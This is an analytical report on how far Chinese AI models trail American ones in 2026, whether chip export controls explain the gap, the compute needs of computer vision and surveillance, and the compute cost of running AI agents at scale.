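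If Chinese labs lost access to American models, they could still distill their own models and one another's open ones. Those models would be weaker, so the labs would probably fall further behind. If distilling American models helps a lab as much as tripling its compute, for example, the formula from Ho and colleagues implies that losing access would add about four months to the delay.

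## How far Chinese models trail, and whether chips explain it

In independent tests, the best Chinese models released in the first half of 2026 were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. A chip shortage alone could produce a gap of that size. But other causes may contribute, and on some measures the gap was shrinking while OpenAI was quadrupling its compute every year.

### Turning scores into months

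Evaluators express the gap in months by comparing a Chinese model with older American ones. They can find the first American model that did equally well and count the months between the two releases. Or they can divide the difference between the Chinese model's score and the best American score by how much the best American score rises each month.

Both methods work with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. Its scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored eight months earlier. The best American model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so the second method gives

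(154.0 − 144.6) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 8 months

The close agreement is partly luck. Epoch AI's error range for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a spread equal to more than five months of progress at that speed. From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap of between four and 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

The two methods give different lags for early 2026. Epoch AI found that from January the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four months behind closed models on average, and 8 points behind. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap equals a lag of about seven months. The two estimates can differ because the frontier rises in jumps. A strong new American model immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't change which older model the Chinese one matches.

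When progress is faster, the same gap in ability also amounts to fewer months. A 7-point gap equals six months of progress at 14 points a year, but 14 months at 6 points a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for models without reasoning. If China stays seven months behind while progress speeds up, the gap in ability is growing.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, uses a method from exam scoring called item response theory. It gives each model a capability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that

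chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

CAISI finds the values that best fit the results, then rescales them so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. To estimate how many months a model trails, CAISI compares its rating with the trend in American models' ratings.

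METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If the best models' horizon doubles every four months, for example, a Chinese model with a quarter of the leader's horizon is two doublings, or eight months, behind. Longer tasks may show a larger gap than short questions do. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested hacking skills, open models were somewhat further behind on long simulated attacks than on narrow tasks, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

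### Results for the models of 2026

CAISI found V4-Pro, released in April, about as capable as GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, similar to GPT-5.2:

| Chinese model | Evaluator | Skills tested | Similar American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | UK AISI | Hacking | Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | About 7 months |
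| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI and UK AISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking skills through most of 2025, so China seems to have caught up somewhat in that area.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July. UK AISI and CAISI tested only its hacking skills and did not convert the results into a lag in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

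Both countries have released stronger models since then, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max in September and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in November. Estimates from the autumn are less precise. *Red Lines*, a Center for a New American Security report published in Chinese translation in September, put China three to 12 months behind. Amodei estimated in November that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

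Several widely quoted reports give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it sound tiny. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

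A percentage gap depends a lot on the test. In CAISI's results, V4-Pro scored 3% lower than GPT-5.5 on one set of competition maths problems, where both got close to full marks, and 44% lower on a test of rewriting programs. Percentage gaps between ratings are even less meaningful, because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. If CAISI added 1,000 to every rating, the odds implied by the ratings would stay the same, but V4-Pro's deficit against GPT-5.5 would shrink from 37% to 20%.

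### Why the gap can look too small or too large

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had been out for only two months. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind:

| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
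| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 78% | 44% |

A developer can raise its scores by training on benchmark questions or similar ones, which would explain why V4-Pro did worse on the two private tests. But it did even worse on the hacking puzzles, which are public. DeepSeek had not included those in its report, so it may have put less work into that skill. Either way, developers' own results make the gap look too small.

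GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, no better than V4-Pro and well below the older Opus 4.6, which scored 60%.

Distillation could also make Chinese models look better than they are, because it transfers familiar skills more easily than the hardest ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. K3 never gained full control of a target program in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 of them on average. This result is consistent with distillation, but K3 would also do this poorly if its lab had trained it little on this skill.

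CAISI's eight-month figure also covers only publicly released models. Anthropic had a much stronger model in internal testing in November, so the gap between what the two countries' labs have built may be larger. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, which would offset some of the difference.

Other choices could make the gap look too large. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, and it decides which skills count. It gave five areas equal weight, so the abstract puzzles, on which V4-Pro did badly, counted as much as three maths tests on which the model nearly matched GPT-5.5. An evaluator can also underrate a model by leaving out a recommended prompt. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on maths without one that Z.ai recommends, but CAISI did use that prompt. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4-Pro's results. UK AISI's similar findings on hacking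 make serious bias less likely.

Customers may care more about value for money, and a company with a fixed budget might see no gap between V4-Pro and American models. The only American model that CAISI found comparable to V4-Pro in both quality and price was GPT-5.4 mini. V4-Pro had a slightly higher rating and was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

The independent tests are the best evidence, and they suggest a gap of four to eight months between released models in mid-2026. Six to eight months is more likely for general ability, since the four-month results come from hacking tests and from an index that relies largely on public benchmarks.

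### What Chinese executives say about compute

Tencent's executives have become much more open about a chip shortage. In November 2023, the company's president, Martin Lau, said it had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for "at least a couple more generations" (Deng, *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*). Two years later, Lau still said Tencent had enough for its own use (Sun, *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*). But the shortage was holding back its cloud business, because the company kept scarce chips for itself.

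In August 2026 Tang Daosheng, who runs that cloud business, wrote in an internal magazine that a severe compute shortage across the company had slowed both model training and products, according to National Business Daily's *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑* (2026). Tang was answering complaints that Tencent was slow in AI, so the shortage was a convenient explanation. He also mentioned that the company had rebuilt Hunyuan several times, which would have taken time however many chips it had.

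The American rule on rented chips then made the problem worse. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said on an earnings call on November 18 (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). He said that training would inevitably suffer and that the next version of Hunyuan might take longer (钛媒体). The company did not expect an immediate effect on inference or cloud revenue (卫夕指北, *小微日活3000万*, 2026), and Lau expected China's own supply chain to catch up (Caixin, *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年*, 2026).

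A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its long-term targets for compute and investment because of changing rules around the world, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Alibaba had been aiming for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, Caixin reported. Wu said the new controls would affect products and services. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45% in the next financial year, after 53% in the latest quarter.

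Wu was more confident about Alibaba's own chips. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," he said, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). He expected T-Head's chips to be fully ready for very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027, and to make up the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027.

Executives usually want to reassure investors on these calls, so their warnings are more believable than their optimism. But the warnings are more about the future than the existing gap. Only Tang's article directly attributes delays that had already happened to a chip shortage.

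### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Reuters reported on November 26, 2026, that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. It also reported that the time between Moonshot's major releases would probably double, to a year or more, if the company lost all its overseas compute. K3 came out in July 2026, so in that case its successor, Kimi K4, would appear in July 2027 at the earliest.

Reuters relied on unnamed sources and also attributed the labs' difficulties to American companies making their models harder to distil. The timing also suggests that the November rule did not cause most of GLM-5.5's delay, since the rule was a week old and existing rentals could continue until February. An older shortage of chips is more plausible, since Kok and colleagues note that Chinese companies were already scrambling for overseas capacity before the rule. The Moonshot report forecasts a delay if the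 company loses access to those chips, but no such delay had happened yet.

Losing rented chips would hurt some companies far more than others. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute. Under the formula from Ho and colleagues, China's delay would grow by only about 1.3 months if every company lost 30%, but a company that lost three quarters of its compute would fall back by about five months. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, an investment bank, thought start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable because they would have to rent from their rivals. He also said that DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

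### Is the gap what a chip shortage would produce?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 7.5 times as much compute as the 233,000 H100-equivalents that each of six leading Chinese developers would have had in spring 2026 if they had equally shared half of China's total. With equally good methods, the formula gives a delay of

0.168 × ln(7.5) ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.62 years

or a little over seven months. The value 0.168 is uncertain, and the different families of Llama models behind it imply delays of roughly four to nine months.

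The measured gap of four to eight months is therefore about what the chip shortage alone would cause. That doesn't prove that chips are the only cause, since Chinese labs could, for example, be losing time for other reasons and making it up by distilling American models.

A shortage of money is another possible reason Chinese models trail. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Even a rich Chinese company has limits. 卫夕指北 reports that Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash at the end of June to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt three months later. But much of that money went on advance payments, which suggests Tencent was trying hard to secure supplies. Z.ai also has little trouble attracting investors. Its market value rose from $7 billion in January to $65 billion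 in July, according to CAISI, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Money probably explains more of the gap from 2023 to 2025 than of the delays in late 2026.

The case for a talent shortage is weaker. Caixin Global reports that China produced 41% of top AI papers, and McGuire, who thinks chips are decisive, considers China at least equal in research talent. The Information reported in September 2025 that a growing number of Chinese researchers in the United States were seriously considering going home. Chinese labs may have less experience running the largest training jobs, but they would need many chips to gain it.

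Chinese companies also have plenty of data from users. Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy had more than ten million daily users by November and processed over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to 卫夕指北. Developers could still be short of good practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which take skilled people and a lot of compute to make.

Chinese labs may also trail because they follow American ones, and this explanation is harder to rule out. A lab that waits for an American company to prove an idea before copying it and training its own model will be several months late however many chips it has. This is consistent with Epoch AI's index, where every top model since 2023 has been American. But Stanford's researchers, using a different measure, found that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", which doesn't fit the explanation. Following is also connected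 to chip shortages, since a lab with few chips has good reason to avoid untested ideas.

### What 2027 could show

OpenAI was on course for about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If the six Chinese developers' compute had not grown since spring, OpenAI would have 30 times as much as each of them, and the formula would give a delay of about a year. If their compute had doubled, the delay would be about ten months. Models trained with these chips should appear during 2027, when the competing explanations predict different things:

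| Main cause | What should happen to the gap in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Too few chips | It grows to about 10–12 months, with start-ups that rent their chips falling back most |
| Harder distillation | It grows even for Chinese labs with plenty of chips |
| Too little money | It grows most for companies that cut spending while chips are available to buy |
| Too little talent | It changes slowly, as researchers move between labs |
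| Following a leader | It stays at about the same number of months, even as the difference in compute grows |

The new chip rule and the stronger defences against distillation arrived at almost the same time, so a wider gap for China as a whole would not show which mattered more. Comparing companies would help, because Alibaba has its own chips and data centres while Moonshot depends on rented ones. If Alibaba's Qwen models keep up and Moonshot's Kimi models fall behind, chips are the likelier cause. Alibaba also has more money, so the comparison would be more convincing if Moonshot could raise funds but still not find chips to rent.

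A sudden increase in supply would be the clearest test of whether chips explain the gap. Beijing has refused to let about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s into the mainland from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. The chips would add more than a fifth to the compute available to Chinese companies in spring 2026. If Beijing let them in and only the labs that received them caught up within a year, it would be hard to argue that chips were a minor cause of the gap.

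## Computer vision and surveillance

A shortage of advanced AI chips does little to limit most computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. A company can train a useful vision model on a handful of chips and often run it inside a camera. China publishes about three times as many vision papers as the United States, and its surveillance companies sell all over the world. But some vision work needs a lot of compute, including generating video, answering questions about images and analysing detailed footage from very many cameras.

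### From a camera to a name

A vision system usually does several fairly simple jobs in a row. To find a wanted person, it first detects the faces in a picture and draws a box around each one. A second neural network, trained to give similar results for two photos of the same person, turns each face into a list of numbers. The system then compares this list with stored ones and reports a match if any is similar enough. Tracking software follows the person from frame to frame, and re-identification software picks out the same person on another camera.

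The search itself takes little arithmetic. If each list has 512 numbers, comparing one face with 12 million others takes about

2 × 512 × 12 million ≈ 12 billion operations

Running the neural network doesn't take much more computing power. ResNet-50, a classic image classifier from 2015, needs about 8 billion operations to process one small picture. At 25 frames a second, that is 0.2 trillion operations a second, which a camera chip with a peak speed of 1 trillion operations a second could manage at 20% utilisation.

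Such a chip would run at about a two-thousandth of an H100's speed. Under the American scoring system for chip exports, it would score 8, compared with about 15,800 for an H100. Chinese factories can make chips like this on older processes, which account for most of SMIC's capacity. Processing images in the camera also saves bandwidth, because the camera can send a short description of each face instead of continuous video.

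### Training a vision model

Training ResNet-50 takes about three times as many operations per picture as running it. The usual recipe goes through 1.28 million labelled photos 90 times:

3 × 8 billion × 1.28 million × 90 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ operations

One H100 at 40% utilisation could do this in about two hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models, is about 30 million times larger.

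The largest vision models have grown much bigger since then. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) describes a Meta model with 7 billion parameters that turns pictures into numbers other software can use for many tasks. It learned from 1.689 billion Instagram images, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of vision models for ultrasound scans. Nobody had to label the images, because one copy of the network learned to match the output of another.

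Its oldest ancestor, DINO, took three days on two servers with eight chips each, as *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) reports. This table compares the models, counting an A100 as a third of an H100:

| Model | Reported training time | Approximate H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Calculated above | 2 |
| DINO | 1,152 hours on older chips | Under 1,152 |
| DINOv2 | 22,016 A100-hours | 7,000 |
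| DINOv3 | 61,440 H100-hours | 61,440 |
| MetaCLIP (learns from images and captions) | 368,640 A100-hours | 120,000 |
| A language model trained with 10²⁶ operations | Calculated at 40% utilisation | 70 million |

DINOv3 took about 30,000 times as much GPU time to train as ResNet-50 would on an H100, but only about a thousandth as much as the language model. A Chinese company can still rent about 750 H100s at one overseas data centre without a licence, enough to train DINOv3 in three and a half days.

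Siméoni and colleagues roughly estimate that the whole project used 9 million chip-hours, so the final training run took less than 1% of the total. The same 750 H100s would need about 500 days to complete the whole project. That would be a serious burden for a start-up, but a site the size of Huawei's Horinger data centre could do the work in under a week.

Most companies don't have to repeat this research, because Meta published DINOv3 along with smaller versions distilled from the full model. The version with about 300 million parameters does nearly as well as the full model on many tasks. Meta also trained a 7-billion-parameter version on 493 million satellite images and distilled it in the same way. The small satellite model estimated tree heights in unfamiliar places with an average error of 3.2 metres, the same as the large one. It was somewhat worse at finding objects such as vehicles,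 scoring 72.7 on a standard test compared with the large model's 76.6.

Adapting a published model to a narrow task takes even less compute. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a project that trained DINOv2 to recognise British wildlife in photos from automatic cameras. Each full run took about 44 minutes on one graphics card and used 3.8 GB of its memory, so an ordinary gaming card would probably have been enough. These figures exclude DINOv2's original training, which Meta paid for. Chip controls don't prevent a Chinese company from benefiting from Meta's compute in the same way.

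### China's share of vision research

The Emerging Technology Observatory, or ETO, counts research papers by field and country. It belongs to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its figures for vision cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 201,008 | 62,601 |
| Share of world total | 35% | 11% |
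| Growth over the period | 101% | 25% |
| Share of the most-cited tenth | 44% | 20% |
| Citations per article | 25.2 | 45.6 |

China's lead is smaller among the most-cited papers, but it still publishes more than twice as many of them as the United States. About 13% of Chinese vision articles are highly cited, compared with 18% of American ones, so the average American paper has more influence. The ten organisations that publish the most vision research are all Chinese, and SenseTime, a Chinese company known for face recognition, publishes more of it than Nvidia or Meta.

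Chinese researchers don't lead by this much in every part of AI. In autonomy research, China and the United States each account for about 26% of the most-cited tenth of papers, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) puts China further ahead in vision. In December 2025 its website, The Strategist, listed computer vision among the technologies with a high risk of Chinese monopoly. According to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, this rating requires the leading country to publish more than three times as much highly cited research as its nearest rival and to have at least eight of the top ten institutions. In ETO's figures, China's ratio is only 2.2. The two organisations cover slightly different years and may classify papers differently, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. ASPI also says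 that it measures research effort, which may predict a country's future technology but does not measure its current technology.

Only a small part of computer vision research is about watching people. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) used a language model to sort about 260,000 vision papers from 2015 to 2019 by the problem they addressed. It counted six problems as surveillance: recognising faces, re-identifying people, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds and detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system. Papers on these problems made up 5.5% of vision papers worldwide, 6% in China and 4% in the United States.

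China's share of the world's surveillance papers grew from 36% in 2015 to 42% in 2019. Its share was highest in re-identification, at 56%, and lower in face recognition, at 39%, according to ID Tech's *China Outpaces West in Surveillance Research, Report Suggests*. China publishes so many surveillance papers mostly because it does a lot of vision research in general. Its high share of re-identification papers is still notable, since police can use re-identification to follow someone across a city.

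Counts of English-language papers probably understate China's work on surveillance. CSET's *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* found that Chinese police and military researchers publish most of their AI papers in Chinese and work on vision more than on any other part of AI. Paper counts also leave out classified work and unpublished company research, and they can't show whether good methods were turned into effective products.

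### Tests of face recognition

Tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) make products easier to compare. The one-to-one test checks whether two photos show the same person, as a passport gate does. The one-to-many test searches for a person in a large collection of photos, as police do.

Chinese companies used to rank at or near the top of these tests. In August 2020, four of the top five developers in the one-to-one test were based in China, including the camera maker Dahua and a Beijing subsidiary of Canon (Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*). In early 2023, CloudWalk and SenseTime led six categories of the one-to-many test between them (Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*). A year later, Megvii, also Chinese, was tied for first place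 in the one-to-one test (ID Tech's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST’s Latest FRTE Report*, 2024).

Chinese developers have been less prominent since. In November 2024 Japan's NEC led four one-to-many categories, although CloudWalk, SenseTime and Megvii were still in the top dozen (Biometric Update's *New algorithms shuffle NIST 1:N facial recognition leaderboard*). In July 2025 QazSmartVision, a company founded in Kazakhstan in 2021, led five categories (Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*). In March 2026 CloudWalk was the only Chinese company of the six named as still among the most accurate in the one-to-one test (Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*). France's IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most one-to-many categories.

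This doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese software got worse. Participation is voluntary, and developers can submit at most one new algorithm every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). A company that stops submitting gradually falls in the rankings as others improve. Chinese companies under American sanctions have less reason to send their best work to an American agency, and some may have stopped submitting.

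The rankings also make small differences look large. In one border-photo category, an algorithm from the American company Iris ID ranked 112th out of more than 350, but it missed only about 1.1% of true matches at a threshold allowing one false match per million comparisons. Good face recognition is now widely available, and the success of a young Kazakh company suggests that a developer can reach the top of the rankings without a large national supply of AI chips.

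Small improvements in accuracy still matter for very large searches. If one comparison in a million gives a false match, comparing a face with 12 million others would produce about 12 false matches, so police need a stricter threshold. IDEMIA cut its errors in one border category by more than 40% in about a year, which could prevent many mistakes at a large border agency.

Faces are much easier to identify in NIST's test photos than in most surveillance footage. The main collection in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) consisted of 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photos of 12.3 million people. A street camera may catch someone from above, in poor light, for less than a second. A high rank in NIST's test is therefore weak evidence about how well a company can identify people in a crowd.

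### Exports and American restrictions

Chinese companies sell complete surveillance systems as well as software. Hikvision and Dahua make cameras, while SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu are better known for image-analysis software. At least 80 countries have adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008, according to CSET's *Designing Alternatives to China's Surveillance State*. Mind Matters' *China Leads the World in Face Recognition Exports* (2023) reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT found that China was the world's leading exporter of face recognition.

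These figures show that Chinese products are in demand, but not that they are technically better. A buyer may choose them because of their price or because one company offers everything. The count of 80 countries also gives a small trial in one city the same weight as a national network.

The United States has put many of these companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, CloudWalk, Megvii and Yitu, on at least one official blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Treasury has its own sanctions. The Pentagon's list makes companies ineligible to compete for defence contracts but does not ban them, according to Biometric Update's *Megvii, Yitu among companies slapped with fresh U.S. sanctions*.

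It is unclear how much business or computing power the companies have lost because of American restrictions. CloudWalk was still among the leaders in NIST's tests in March 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) complained that at least 14 Chinese companies with worrying ties to China's military and intelligence services, including Hikvision, had products on an FBI list of certified equipment. The companies can advertise certified products as FBI-approved, but certification doesn't show how many they sell. The restrictions have clearly not driven the companies out of business but may have slowed their growth or made some components more expensive.

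The restrictions can do little to stop the work that needs the least compute. A listed company can download an open vision model, adapt it on a few graphics cards and run it on a Chinese camera chip.

### Data, cameras and databases

Chips are seldom the main difficulty in building an ordinary surveillance system. Developers also need suitable data. Methods like DINOv3's have reduced the need for labels by letting a general model learn from unlabelled pictures, but a company still needs labelled examples to teach the model a particular task and check that it works. For re-identification, that means footage of the same people on several cameras, which is hard to collect without the camera operators' help.

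In China, the government often holds the data that facial recognition needs. All levels of government there have worked to adopt AI, according to *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Police contracts can give a company revenue and possibly access to footage, while government identity photos supply the names to match to faces. An American competitor would find it hard to get the same data, even with more chips.

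The cameras also have to be in the right places, and somebody has to pay for and maintain them. A better model can't recover a face that the camera never captured clearly.

The system also has to connect camera footage with other records. CSET notes that Chinese platforms combine several government databases and support command centres. Police can then link a face to an identity, and possibly to records such as addresses or vehicles. Making old databases work together takes engineers and the cooperation of many agencies, but little AI compute.

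Xinjiang shows how much surveillance a government could carry out with older hardware. In January 2022, nine months before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, Acharya and colleagues wrote that security forces there reportedly used face recognition and a central police platform to monitor 13 million Uyghurs. China could still buy Nvidia's best chips at the time, so this doesn't prove that Chinese chips would have been enough. But the export controls came too late to prevent that kind of surveillance, and they did not take away the chips it ran on.

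### Where vision needs a lot of compute

The cost of watching many cameras depends on how closely the system looks. Suppose a city analyses video from a million cameras on H100s at 40% utilisation:

| Model and picture | Frames per second | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, small pictures | 25 | 500 |
| DINOv3's 300-million-parameter version, small pictures | 25 | 10,000 |
| The same version, full high definition | 25 | 720,000 |
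| Language model with 16 billion active parameters, small pictures | 1 | 21,000 |

All four figures are rough estimates and exclude the compute needed to decode the video. The small pictures are about 250 pixels on each side, and the language model processes each one as 256 tokens. The high-definition picture has about 32 times as many patches as a small one, and attention accounts for more than half of its compute.

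Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, warned that governments could soon do "real-time surveillance using a single supercomputer" on millions of people (CSET). By these calculations, a site with Horinger's 81,000 H100e could run DINOv3 on small pictures from about 8 million cameras, but on full high-definition pictures from only about 110,000. The 45,000 H100e that Corvino guessed for all of China's surveillance, military and industrial AI would not be nearly enough to analyze footage from every camera in the country in detail.

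Police could analyse one frame a second instead of 25, which would reduce the high-definition figure from 720,000 H100s to about 29,000. A small model in each camera could also detect people or vehicles and send only those parts of the picture to a larger model. This saves a lot of compute, but the larger model never receives anything the small one misses.

With models that combine vision and language, an officer could search for everyone who left a bag on a platform, instead of matching a known face. In the calculation above, the language model takes about a thousand times as many operations per picture as ResNet-50. A model that must also reason well needs the same large training runs as other language models.

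Linking pictures to captions takes less compute, but developers still trained two leading models of this kind, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, on more than 40 billion pairs of images and text. Siméoni and colleagues gave DINOv3 a similar ability and found it slightly worse than both at classifying whole pictures from descriptions. It was better at marking the area that a description referred to, which suggests that using more data and compute doesn't produce the best results on every visual task.

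Generating video takes more compute than recognising what is in it. A five-second clip contains more than a hundred frames, and most video models start with random noise and refine the whole clip many times. At $2 per chip-hour, the final training run of the vision model DINOv3 would cost about $123,000. Denain and Wu's estimate for MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 is 40 to 400 times higher. After training, each clip also takes more compute to generate than to analyse, so a chip shortage would limit a Chinese company with many users much more in video generation than in face recognition.

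## AI agents and the compute they use

A capable AI agent uses between half a minute and an hour of a single H100's time on a long task, so a chip shortage barely affects a small company that wants a few agents. Serving agents to millions of people takes far more compute. In 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all limited access to their models when demand exceeded their compute.

### Three separate costs

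An agent is a model plus a program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The program carries it out, adds the result to a record of the work and sends that record to the model, which chooses the next action. Somebody has to train the model, write the program and pay for the chips that run the model.

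Training takes the most compute up front, but a company can avoid it by downloading an open-weight model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, which its users don't have to repeat. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within about two weeks of launch.

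Writing an agent's program takes engineers but very few AI chips. Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy began with a developer-tools team that Tencent nearly cut to save money around 2022, according to Caixin's *腾讯为AI智能体打通多款产品 WorkBuddy的Token消耗超越元宝* (2026). Companies can also reuse one another's programs. Z.ai's coding subscription works with more than 20 tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, as Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*.

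The third cost, running the agent, grows with every task.

### One task, and a million

Suppose an agent processes 2 million tokens to finish a task, using a model with 40 billion active parameters:

2 × 40 billion × 2 million = 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

An H100 would do this in under three minutes at its 16-bit peak, about 13 minutes at 20% utilisation and 54 minutes at 5%. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the task costs $0.45 at 20% utilisation and $1.80 at 5%.

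A million such tasks a day would need about 9,400 H100s at 20% utilisation or 37,000 at 5%, assuming requests arrive evenly over the day. If they all arrived during eight office hours, the company would need three times as many chips, which would sit idle at night.

### What caching saves

These figures assume that all 2 million tokens are new to the model, but agents mostly reread old ones. If each of 50 steps adds 1,600 tokens to the record and the model rereads the whole record every time, it processes

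1,600 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) ≈ 2 million tokens

Only 80,000 of these tokens are new. If the company keeps the KV cache from earlier steps, the model can skip most of the arithmetic for the other 96%. The task then takes about 32 seconds of an H100's time at 20% utilisation. DeepSeek reported a similar share in real use, with 97.2% of the input to its V4.1-Flash service already in its cache.

The saving is somewhat smaller in practice, because attention still has to search the stored text. The cache also takes up memory while the agent waits for a tool or a person. According to an analysis cited in Southern Metropolis Daily's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026), DeepSeek stopped supporting old, inactive conversations in November to free this memory for active users.

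Caching doesn't help much with the tokens an agent writes, because the chip still has to read every active parameter from memory for each new token. With a single user, an H100 would run the model in this example at under 1% of its peak speed. Serving many users at once raises utilisation, but the chip has to read each agent's cache separately, and these caches are large because agents' records are long. A utilisation of 5% is therefore a reasonable assumption for much of this work.

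### What Chinese models can do as agents

Chinese open-weight models are good enough for a lot of office and coding work. Shen reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in Arena AI's ranking for front-end code, the part of a program that users see. Arena ranks models by people's votes, so its ranking is weak evidence of how well they handle long tasks. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 scored only slightly more than half as high as GPT-5.5.

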